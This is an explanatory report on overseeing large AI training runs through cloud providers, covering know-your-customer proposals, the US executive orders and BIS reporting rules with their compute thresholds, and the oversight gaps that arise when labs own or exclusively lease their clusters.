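# AI training outside the cloud: self-owned data centers, offshore compute and the reach of oversight rules

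## Oversight through cloud providers, and the ways to train without one

Developers train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models on clusters, groups of many thousands of specialized chips wired together closely enough to work on one model. In the early 2020s, few developers could afford to build a cluster, and most rented time on one from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Governments and researchers saw this as a possible way to oversee AI training. A cloud company knows who its customers are and how much computing power (compute) each of them uses, so a government can ask the company who is training a very powerful model. In 2021, a US executive order directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify who opens an account, in order to counter hacking. From 2023, several proposals applied the idea to AI training.

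Oversight through cloud providers requires a separate company that supplies the developer's computing power. A developer that buys and houses its own chips has no such provider. One that leases a whole facility or trains in another country may have a provider that is too closely tied to the developer, or too far outside the regulator's reach, to help much with oversight.

### Training runs and clusters

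Current AI models are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In a training run, a cluster passes data through the network, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats until the developer stops the run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of building a model. The amount of compute depends mainly on the number of weights, the volume of data and how often the run goes over the same data. The work in a run is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

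Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate the size of a run by multiplying four numbers. The formula, which appears in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), is:

compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP/s of one chip × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

A 2023 US executive order required reports once training reached 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this much computation would take 90 days on around 60,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, or nearly 15,000 years on a single one, with the chips running at 34 percent of their peak speed.

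The estimate is somewhat cautious because it implies a peak of only about 630 trillion operations per second for each chip. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI through public data, lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A lab that could train entirely at 8-bit precision would need fewer than 20,000 of the chips for the same 90 days, if utilization stayed the same.

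The chips have to be close together because they keep exchanging partial results, and slow links would leave them idle. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large runs required chips in one place. That requirement may loosen, since Epoch AI names training across several clusters as one way for developers to keep scaling up once runs stop getting longer. Single sites have meanwhile become far larger. The largest known data center, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s by Epoch AI's count. On Heim and colleagues' ratio of chips to days, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight days.

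### Why regulators looked to the cloud

Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to trace. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to oversee. A large cluster is hard to hide because it fills a big building and draws a great deal of power. Only one party at a time can use a given chip, so a government can deny someone access to chips. The work chips do can be counted, and very few firms can make the best chips.

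Knowing where the clusters are doesn't show who uses them. The large cloud companies rented out most of their capacity, and Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that most AI development ran on rented chips. The researchers therefore wanted cloud companies to check their customers and report large usage, and developers to report too.

Controlling rented access also has an advantage over banning chip sales. A seller cannot recall a chip or control its use once it has left the country, but a cloud provider can ration access by the hour and shut it off at any moment, as Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Since each provider serves many developers, a regulator would have to deal with only a few firms. These advantages depend on developers continuing to rent. Egan and Heim expected most to do so, because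 the amount of compute AI requires made it impractical for them to build and run their own data centers.

### The know-your-customer scheme

Egan and Heim modeled their approach on banking rules. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, US banks must identify their customers, find out who owns or controls corporate ones, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. American cloud companies had no such duties in 2023, even for customers who wanted the most advanced chips.

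The scheme starts with a threshold of total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested the amount used to train the leading models of the time, GPT-4 or Claude 2, so that only a handful of customers would fall under the rules. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute. A provider bills by the chip-hour and can convert the bill into FLOP without looking at the customer's code or data.

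A customer whose use will cross the threshold must prove its identity. The provider collects proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and personal details of key staff and beneficial owners (anyone who has substantial control over the company or holds at least 25 percent of it). It checks these against government registries. It also asks in general terms what the compute is for and, where relevant, looks into anyone the customer sublets it to.

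A customer's compute use builds up over time, and neither the customer nor the provider may know at the start how much it will total. Egan and Heim therefore want warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without having passed the checks would lose access. They expected few surprises, because an order of this size costs tens of millions of dollars and goes through a sales team, and most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more. But the warning levels work less well now that clusters are faster. The 80 percent warning leaves 18 days to act if a run takes 90 days to reach the threshold, but about a day and a half on a cluster as fast as the one in New Carlisle.

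The provider records each time it grants or refuses compute above the threshold, but it reports to the government only on customers who match a high-risk profile that the government defines. Egan and Heim list possible signs of high risk: a place on a sanctions list or on the Entity List (foreign parties that need a license to receive US technology), strong ties to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, or a request for much more compute than the leading models typically take. An American lab with known investors and an order of the usual size would probably match none of these, so the record of its training run would stay with the provider unless someone asked for it.

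The government could also direct a provider to pause or end service to a customer that breaks the rules. Egan and Heim add fines for providers, spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers, drawing on the history of banking. Banks largely neglected their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Bank customers learned to split transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring. A developer could split up a training project in the same way. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about their customers so that they can catch this, although US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another.

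### What a provider can and cannot see

Heim and colleagues expanded the identity check into four roles for the cloud provider. As a securer, the provider protects models from theft with locks, guards and network defenses. As a record keeper, it stores how much computing power each customer used. As a verifier, it checks that a customer's activity matches what the customer has declared, and as an enforcer, it limits or ends access. In many cases, the provider would report its information only after a violation or in response to a warrant. When they wrote, the Commerce Department was drafting a rule about the foreign customers of cloud companies. Heim and colleagues wanted the record keeping to cover domestic developers as well. The 2023 order required those developers to report their own large runs to the government, but there was no method in place for checking the reports.

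Cloud providers already have most of the evidence that oversight would need. They know which chips a customer ordered, how many, how the network connects them and how many hours they ran. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find these billing data very difficult or impossible to falsify. The systems used to maintain a cluster also log its power draw and the traffic between machines, and some providers record how heavily each chip is used.

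A provider can use such data to estimate how much compute a customer has consumed, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The simplest method multiplies the number of chips by the hours used and an assumed utilization rate. The result is an upper limit on the size of any single training run, because the customer may have divided the compute among many small models or used it to answer users' questions. Egan and Heim note that a developer's experiments can bring its total compute to two to four times that of the final run. A customer could keep each provider's total below the threshold by starting a run with one provider and continuing it with another, but each would still see that the customer had rented a cluster fast enough for a reportable run.

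The other technique is workload classification, which distinguishes training runs from other kinds of job. In a frontier-scale run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the outside internet, whereas a cluster that serves users has constant outside traffic. Researchers have trained classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using a Massachusetts Institute of Technology dataset of over 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues treat that figure with caution because the researchers had mostly run the labeled jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and a 5 percent error rate may be far too high when an error means a false report to a regulator. A customer can also disguise a training run, though this makes the run less efficient.

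A provider does not normally see the customer's code, the training data, the model's design or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Cloud companies promise this privacy in their terms of service, and some sell "confidential computing," in which the hardware blocks the provider's access to the customer's data and code. Heim and colleagues hope the same hardware will one day let a customer prove a single fact about a training run without revealing anything else, but nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when they wrote. Under "bare metal" rental, where the customer runs all the software on the machines, the provider controls little beyond the network.

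Each provider also sees only its own customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes audits that would add up each customer's compute from allocation logs and billing records, though providers would likely have to share information for this to work. Classification also becomes less accurate when a developer splits training across several providers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and colleagues still considered splitting a hard way to evade oversight. If the threshold is just above the largest existing models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with large clusters to spare and hide what it was doing from all of them. This is a good argument about customers who stay in the cloud, but it doesn't apply to a lab that can afford its own hardware.

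### Ways to obtain compute

Some arrangements fall between renting by the hour and owning everything. In a dedicated lease, one lab has sole use of a cluster or facility that someone else owns. A lab can also buy its own chips and put them in rented space, with the landlord supplying the building, power and cooling. Large technology groups often build their own data centers. Google's and Meta's AI labs get their compute from their parent companies, whereas, according to Epoch AI, cloud partners own almost all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

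| Arrangement | Who holds the chips | Who could observe the run | Is that party independent of the lab? | The same arrangement abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud rental | The cloud company | The cloud company, through billing, network and power data | Usually yes | A cloud company still holds the chips and observes. It is still independent, but a foreign one answers to its own government first |
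| Dedicated lease | The owner of the facility | The owner, with less detail if the lab runs all the software | Partly: a separate company, but often a business partner with one main customer | The owner still holds the chips and observes, with the same partial independence, and may have no duties toward the lab's home government |
| Own chips in rented space | The lab or its corporate group | The landlord, mainly through electricity use | Yes, but it sees little | The lab's group still holds the chips. A foreign landlord is independent and sees equally little |
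| Own building | The lab or its corporate group | The lab's own staff; the power company sees total demand | Staff no, power company yes | The lab's group still holds the chips. Outside its own staff, only a foreign power company sees anything |

When a data center is leased to a single AI developer, the owner's independence from that developer can vary. Amazon reportedly built the Indiana campus for Anthropic, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is its sole or main user. Amazon has the same oversight tools there as any cloud company, but it also has a close financial tie to the customer it would be watching. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both gain from fast progress, and they call for extra outside scrutiny. The owner can also be a rival. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, which develops its own frontier models, as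 the owner of Colossus 1, the largest cluster in late 2024, and Anthropic as the user. A rival has less reason to shield its tenant, though it still risks losing the rent.

The landlord of rented space is independent of its tenant but poorly placed to monitor training, because it charges for space and electricity and has no reason to count chip-hours. It does meter power, and large training runs show up as long periods of high use, which is why *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* includes power monitoring among its methods. Heim and colleagues treat power as rough evidence that can help set bounds on the size and type of a job, but consumption does not rise in simple proportion to the work done. A landlord could probably tell that a cluster had been running heavily for months, but not whose model was trained or whether one run or several had used the power.

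Foreign data centers add a legal problem to these practical ones. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run, most of them owned by American technology companies. A US rule could cover those companies' foreign sites, though enforcement might be difficult. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after American authorities had trouble getting data that US companies stored abroad. If a foreign firm owns the cluster, the US government depends largely on the host country for oversight. Egan and Heim wanted allied governments to adopt matching rules, with the threat of withholding American chips as a fallback. Heim and colleagues add that one country acting alone would push risky projects toward places with less scrutiny.

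### When the owner keeps the records

Both papers acknowledge that a lab might have no outside provider. Egan and Heim discuss this in a box on the meaning of "compute provider." They leave open the possibility of the scheme covering in-house compute, and suggest that large technology companies could monitor their own use and keep the same kind of records. They leave the details to further research. They also expect that the president would have to grant additional authority to cover in-house compute, because the 2021 order dealt with companies that sell cloud services.

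Heim and colleagues take a firmer position, counting a company such as Meta, which supplies compute mainly to itself, as a provider. They acknowledge that some leading AI firms run their own data centers, and they think a company should not be able to escape the rules by labeling its use internal or failing to name itself as a customer.

Parts of the scheme would also work on a lab that owns its data center. The threshold would carry over, since a lab knows its own chips, hours and utilization better than any cloud company. The identity check would be mostly unnecessary, although a government could still require the lab to disclose who controls it. The records would have some value because investigators could use them after an accident to trace which run produced the model. If false entries were illegal, employees could report them and prosecutors could bring charges.

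When a lab trains a model on its own cluster, no second company keeps a record of the compute used. A cloud bill is believable partly because the provider wants payment for every chip-hour and the customer will not pay for hours it did not use. If a lab with its own cluster trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP but records 0.9 × 10^26, no other company's records would show the discrepancy. There is also no provider that could cut off the lab's access to the chips. A regulator with the right legal authority could order the lab to stop, but the lab's own staff would have to carry out the order.

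Heim and colleagues similarly conclude that verification and enforcement both weaken when the developer and provider are the same entity. They write that the regulator may then need whistleblower schemes, direct inspections or rules like those for corporations that run their own banks. An owner's records can support these measures but are a poor substitute for them.

Technical methods might restore part of the outside check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had not trained a model above some threshold. The developer would provide verification of every workload in its data centers, show that none contributed to such a run, and show that together they account for the site's full capacity. The last condition separates this from an ordinary self-report, but it is hard to meet. By Heim and colleagues' figures, a run of 10^26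 FLOP takes 5.4 million chip-days. A site equivalent to 700,000 H100s offers about 255 million chip-days a year, so leaving just over 2 percent of that capacity unaccounted for would be enough to hide the run.

The verifier also has to know how many chips the lab owns, including any at sites it has not disclosed. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry in which chip makers and resellers would report each transfer of advanced chips. If governments could agree to set one up, the verifier would have a count from someone other than the owner.

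Proofs generated by an owner's processors can be trusted only if the processors themselves can be. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding this dependence with a gateway device that would use network taps to capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. The design is still schematic, and the device would produce raw evidence of compute use that someone would have to interpret. The owner would also have to allow its installation, voluntarily or because a law required it, whereas a cloud company collects its evidence through routine billing.

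## 2021 to January 2025: US rules for cloud customers and for owners of large clusters

From 2021 to January 2025, the US government worked on two requirements. One would have made cloud companies check their foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. The other made the developers of such models, and anyone who held a large cluster, report to the government themselves. Only the second requirement could apply to a lab that trained on its own chips, because such a lab had no cloud company to report on it. The Commerce Department put the second requirement into effect in a limited form in January 2024, and a new president revoked the order behind it a year later.

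### Identity checks on foreign customers

The US rules for cloud customers began as a measure against hacking. A foreign hacker could rent an American server, attack from it and move to another provider before investigators got any records. Some rented through foreign resellers, which might not know who their customers were. President Trump signed the first order, Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, connect it to the SolarWinds breach, which came to light in 2020. Hackers linked to Russia had entered US government networks, partly by hijacking cloud services that Microsoft managed.

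The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which rent out raw computing power over a network, to verify the identity of every foreign person who opened or kept an account. The Commerce Secretary could also make providers refuse or restrict accounts from a country or person with a record of using American servers for hacking. The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1970s law that gives the president wide emergency powers and also underlies US sanctions. The emergency was hacking from abroad, and the order dealt only with foreign customers.

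The Department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. Industry resisted, and the work stalled until President Biden revived it on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110 on the safe development of AI. Section 4.2(c) added a reporting duty, under which US providers would have to tell the Department when a foreign person used their service to train a large model that could help with hacking (Federal Register, 2023). The order applied this duty only to training by foreign customers and dealt with American developers separately, whereas Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme, from the same year, would have applied to any customer above the compute threshold.

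The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, proposed rules under both orders. Each provider would write its own identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number. It would also log the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. The provider could choose how to check identities, as long as its methods gave it a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

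Most of this information would stay with the provider unless investigators asked for it. The provider would certify its program to the Department once a year, but the certification would mainly cover procedures and totals, such as how many foreign customers the provider had failed to verify.

Large training runs were an exception. A provider would have to report a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a model above the threshold within 15 days of the transaction occurring or the provider learning of it. A provider that deliberately avoided finding out would count as knowing. The report would identify the customer and its owners, estimate the number of operations in the run, give the expected start and end dates, and name the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected the model's weights and list any security breaches that had exposed them in the past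 four years. Foreign resellers would send the same information to the US provider, which would pass it on.

The Department illustrated the duty with four hypothetical cases. In the simplest, a foreign company signs a contract to train a large model on an American provider's machines. In another, a US company invests in a foreign one and pays part of the investment in computing credits. The investor would have to report if it had reason to believe that the foreign company would use the credits to train such a model. A project that started below the threshold would have to be reported if it later grew past it.

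A provider that broke the rules risked a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For willful violations, the maximum was a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

### Who counted as foreign, and what counted as cloud

The proposal classed everyone as foreign except US citizens and permanent residents, people located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. A cloud company would therefore have had nothing to report if a lab incorporated in Delaware with American owners rented a cluster to train a model of any size.

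The provider would also have had to identify a customer's beneficial owners, the individuals who controlled it or held a large stake. If a founder who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident controlled a Delaware company from abroad, the provider would have had to verify the founder's identity. It is less clear whether the provider would have had to report the company's training runs. The duty covered transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person," and a Delaware company is not a foreign person. But the report had to name either the foreign customer or the customer's foreign beneficial owner, which suggests that the Department of Commerce meant to cover some American companies with foreign owners. None of the department's four examples includes such a company.

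A US lab's overseas office counted as American if it was a branch, because a branch was part of the same legal entity, but as foreign if it was a subsidiary incorporated there. Whether a cloud company had to report a training run could therefore depend on which entity signed the contract, even if the team, the model and the rented machines were the same.

The provider also had to be American. Some commenters in 2021 had argued that covering the foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies would go beyond Order 13984, and the Department agreed to exclude the subsidiaries. A foreign lab renting from such a subsidiary might have avoided the rule, unless the subsidiary was reselling its parent's services.

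The Department's definition of IaaS covered any service in which the customer contracts with a third party for access to underlying hardware that the customer does not manage or control. This included "dedicated" and "bare metal" services, in which one customer has all the capacity of a physical computer. A foreign lab with a dedicated lease from a US company would therefore normally have counted as a cloud customer, even if it was the only customer at the site.

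A lab that bought its own chips was outside the rule whatever its nationality, because no provider was supplying it with computing power. In the Department's fourth example, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a third company's building. The company doing the training would have had to report, but the building's owner would not. By the same logic, a foreign lab that installed its own chips in an American data center would probably have been outside the rule too, since its landlord would have supplied space and power but no processing.

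### Objections to the cloud rule, and its fate

Most of the 2021 commenters expected the identity checks to be burdensome, and many expected substantial costs. The Department responded by letting each provider fit its program to its size and risks. A provider with an approved program against abuse could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks, though not from reporting large training runs. The Department estimated the annualized cost to industry at $270,672 to $171.7 million. The range is wide because the Department did not know how many resellers would have to comply. It counted about 25 core providers but as many as 1,837 firms in all.

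Its estimate for a single training report was 20 minutes, which looks low. A provider knows how many chips a customer has rented but not how the customer protects its model weights or whether anyone has stolen them. Allison and Triolo expected providers to need new procedures to get these details and to rely largely on what customers told them.

Some commenters wanted any rule to be consistent with European and Californian data protection law. The Department responded that those laws either did not protect the information it wanted or made exceptions for this kind of use. Others warned that restrictions on foreign accounts would drive customers to foreign cloud providers. The proposal would require the Secretary to consider the competitive harm to US providers before imposing such restrictions. A few commenters thought skilled hackers would get around any identity check, and the Department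 did not answer them directly.

Allison and Triolo raised the question of legal authority. Legal scholars had already criticized the first Trump administration for stretching IEEPA, and a successful court challenge to its use could weaken the sanctions that rest on the same law. Foreign governments also had complaints, and a group of French AI experts had told President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could slow other countries' progress in AI. Allison and Triolo did not think these objections would stop the rule, since it would at first apply to only a handful of foreign companies rich enough to train the largest models. They expected the Department to try to finish it by the end of 2024.

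AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In spring 2026, more than two years after the proposal, cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share information about them with the government, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*.

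The missing rule might have helped in the case of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government. The university used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips remotely through Amazon Web Services, although US export controls barred it from buying them. Reuters journalists found this in Chinese procurement documents. The export rules at the time did not stop Chinese customers from using controlled chips through a cloud company, a gap that Heim and Egan (2023) had pointed out to the Commerce Department in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*.

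Under the proposed rule, Amazon would have had to verify the university's identity or make sure that a reseller did. Investigators could then have asked for the record, but Amazon would have had to send it to the government unprompted only if the university was training a model above the threshold. To cover smaller users, Heim and Egan had suggested that cloud companies tell the Department every six months how much computing power customers in each region had contracted for. Such totals could have shown a sharp rise in Chinese use, though a single university would hardly have stood out.

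### The duty on developers and cluster owners

Section 4.2(a) of Order 14110 applied to American labs whether or not they were cloud customers. Companies that were developing very large general-purpose models, or showed an intent to, had to keep the government informed of their training plans, how they protected the training process and the finished weights, and who owned and held those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful.

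The section separately required any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied to cloud companies, labs with their own data centers and firms that had never trained a model. Of the federal measures of the period, it came closest to creating the register of large clusters that a regulator would need if labs stopped renting compute.

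The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose these duties. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models of this kind. The duty therefore had some effect, but mainly on developers the government already knew about. A company that had bought a large cluster but that BIS did not know as a developer might not have received the survey.

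### Quarterly reports under the BIS proposal

In September 2024, BIS proposed to replace the one-time survey with quarterly reports. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would require a US person to notify BIS by email if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the relevant threshold, or planned to do so within six months. Notifications would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October.

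BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The questions had to cover training activities, the protection of model weights, test results and other safety matters. This minimum list omitted a cluster's location and computing power, although the order required companies to report both. BIS could add questions and would presumably have asked about them.

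The proposal used much the same definition of a US person as the cloud rule. A US lab could not have avoided the proposed rule by building abroad in its own name, because foreign branches counted as US persons and the definition of a cluster did not require it to be in the United States. A foreign subsidiary was not a US person, so the rule would have applied to its cluster only if BIS treated the US parent as the one acquiring the cluster or conducting the training run.

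The table below shows who would have had to report if BIS and the Department had finalized both proposals, given a run and a cluster above the thresholds.

| Who trains, and on what | Cloud company's report on the run | Developer's report on the run | Report on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lab with American owners, renting from a US cloud company | No | Yes | From the cloud company |
| Foreign lab abroad, renting from a US cloud company | Yes | No | From the cloud company |
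| US lab with American owners and a dedicated lease from a US company | No | Yes | From the owner, and possibly from the lab as well |
| US lab with its own chips, at home or in a foreign branch | No | Yes | From the lab |
| Foreign subsidiary of a US lab, with its own chips abroad | No | Unclear | Unclear |

If a US lab rented a cluster, the cloud company would have reported the cluster to BIS and the lab would have reported the training run, so BIS could have compared the two reports. The reporting duty also covered labs that owned their chips, but both reports would then have come from the lab.

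### The Defense Production Act

For these reports, BIS used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to make sure that American industry can supply the national defense. The Act lets the government study an industry's capabilities and demand the information it needs to do so. BIS did not rely on IEEPA because that law concerns foreign threats, and the duty to report fell on Americans.

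BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that large general-purpose models could improve all of these products. In its view, the government therefore needed to know how many US companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so, in case it needed to encourage more. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military use, and whether an enemy could use similar ones to build weapons.

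This reasoning fits a survey of the industry better than it fits safety regulation. It explains why BIS wanted to know about a lab with no military customers, since such a lab is still part of the country's industrial capacity. The proposal would have required companies to report to BIS, but it would not have let BIS stop a training run or make a developer fix a dangerous model.

The Act permits the government to go further and inspect a company's books, records, premises and property and take sworn testimony. An inspector could have counted an owner's chips and read its usage logs, which could have partly made up for the lack of a separate bill kept by a cloud company. The proposed rule made no provision for routine inspections and relied on notices and written answers.

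### The thresholds in chips and days

The order set temporary thresholds and required the Department to update them. BIS kept the numbers for computing power but changed the description of a cluster. For cloud companies' reports on foreign customers, the order set a separate default that would apply until the Department chose another.

| | Order 14110: developers and cluster holders | BIS proposal | Order 14110: default for cloud reports on foreigners |
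|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster that meets the conditions below |
| Peak speed of the cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second | 10^20 operations per second |
| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second | Over 100 gigabits per second |
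| Location | A single data center | No condition | A single data center |

The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. BIS planned to address this threshold in a separate survey.

The network condition distinguishes a cluster that can train one model from a warehouse of loosely connected computers. Both texts required the machines to be "transitively connected," meaning that each can reach every other through a chain of fast links. BIS's higher speed threshold, 300 gigabits per second, would have excluded some slower clusters that the order covered. BIS also dropped the single-site condition, which would have brought in clusters that spanned several buildings, as long as the links between them were fast enough. This would have closed a loophole in the order, under which an owner could have avoided coverage by dividing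 its chips between two neighboring data centers. BIS did not explain either change.

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The threshold for a cluster in H100s is therefore:

10^20 FLOP/s ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s per chip = 100,000 chips

If the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, such a cluster reaches the threshold for a training run in:

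10^26 FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A lab with 50,000 H100s needs about 58 days for the same run. It never has to report its cluster, but it still has to report the run, because the run threshold counts total computation regardless of speed. A company willing to wait another month can therefore easily avoid the cluster threshold.

Conversely, a lab with 100,000 chips could have stopped each run at 9 × 10^25 operations, after about 26 days. It would have had to report its cluster but not its runs. BIS would at least have known that the lab had enough capacity for a dozen runs of 10^26 operations a year, and could have asked how the lab was using that capacity. A lab that kept both its cluster and its runs slightly below the thresholds would not have had to report anything.

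The default for cloud companies was weaker because a foreign customer's run counted only if it both took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster above the threshold. A foreign lab that rented 50,000 H100s for 58 days would have finished a run of 10^26 operations without any report to the government.

The figure of 100,000 chips also depends on the number format, which neither the order nor the BIS proposal specified. The H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which would lower the threshold to about 50,500 chips, still just above the cluster of 50,000. BIS did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, in line with industry custom. Owners were also to ignore "sparsity," a technique that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation and that manufacturers use to advertise higher speeds.

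### Objections to the reports

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them technology companies with ample resources. It expected the reports to take a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies, which is a small expense next to the cost of 100,000 chips. The estimate would have become less reliable as clusters grew. The New Carlisle campus is about seven times over the threshold. BIS expected more companies to exceed the thresholds over time but noted that it could raise them to limit how many had to report.

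Confidentiality was a more serious concern. A central file on the location of the largest clusters, the plans of every leading lab and the weaknesses its testers had found would be valuable to a spy or a competitor. BIS acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and replied that the Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish or disclose it unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. That ban does not protect the file from theft, however. BIS particularly wanted comments on how to collect and store the data, as well as on the quarterly schedule and the thresholds, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

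In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a submission for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. The general argument against them is that the computing power used to train a model is an unreliable guide to how dangerous it is. Heim and Egan had defended a threshold of 10^26 operations the year before. They called it imperfect but argued that it excluded the models that existed at the time and would cover the next generation, which might carry serious new risks.

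The objection has less force against a rule about clusters. The threshold only has to identify the few sites where someone could train a frontier model, and a measure of computing speed does that reasonably well. A regulator can count a cluster's chips even though it cannot judge how dangerous the cluster's future models will be. BIS never published a response to the comments because it did not issue a final rule.

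### California's SB 1047

While BIS was working on its proposal, California's legislature passed a bill with duties for both groups. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, defined a computing cluster in nearly the same terms as Order 14110, with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second and links of over 100 gigabits per second. Operators of such clusters would have needed written procedures for customers who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, mainly one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

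The operator would have had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the computing power for, and then assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would also have had to keep records of the customer's access for the state's attorney general, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

This part of the bill went further than the federal cloud proposal, because it covered American customers as well as foreign ones and gave the operator a way to stop a run. It was also closer to the know-your-customer schemes that researchers had proposed. But it would have placed no requirements on a lab that trained its own model on its own cluster, because such a lab had no customer to identify.

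Other parts of the bill would have required developers of covered models to write a safety plan and be able to shut the models down, regardless of who owned the chips. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

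### What the revocation ended

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, within hours of returning to office. Three days later, he ordered federal agencies to review the actions they had taken under it and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with the new administration's policy.

The revocation ended both the instruction to collect reports from developers and cluster holders and the temporary thresholds. BIS had not yet made its proposal final, so companies were not yet filing quarterly reports. The Defense Production Act remained in force, as did an older order that delegates its powers to the Commerce Department. BIS could still survey the industry if the administration wanted it to, but it was no longer under an order to do so.

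The revocation did not cover Order 13984, which Trump himself had signed. The identity checks for foreign cloud customers therefore still had a presidential order behind them, but the AI training reports in the same proposal no longer did. The identity checks could never have applied to a lab that used its own chips. The duty to report a large cluster, which had applied to every American owner, had ended.

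## 2024 to 2026: how leading labs came to own or exclusively lease their computers

In September 2024, when BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports, Elon Musk's AI company xAI was running about 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee. The cluster, Colossus 1, was about the size at which owners would have had to start reporting. xAI owned the chips, so no cloud company had a record of what it trained on them. The largest known cluster now has nearly 15 times as much computing power, and SpaceX, which has since acquired xAI, owns that one too. But OpenAI and Anthropic still rent almost all the chips they use.

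### How much still runs on rented chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data to cover about 500 clusters that opened between 2019 and early 2025. Each stood on one campus, had chips suited to AI training and reached at least 1 percent of the speed of the world's fastest AI cluster at the time. Companies' share of the computing power rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15. About 75 percent of the computing power was in the United States and 15 percent in China.

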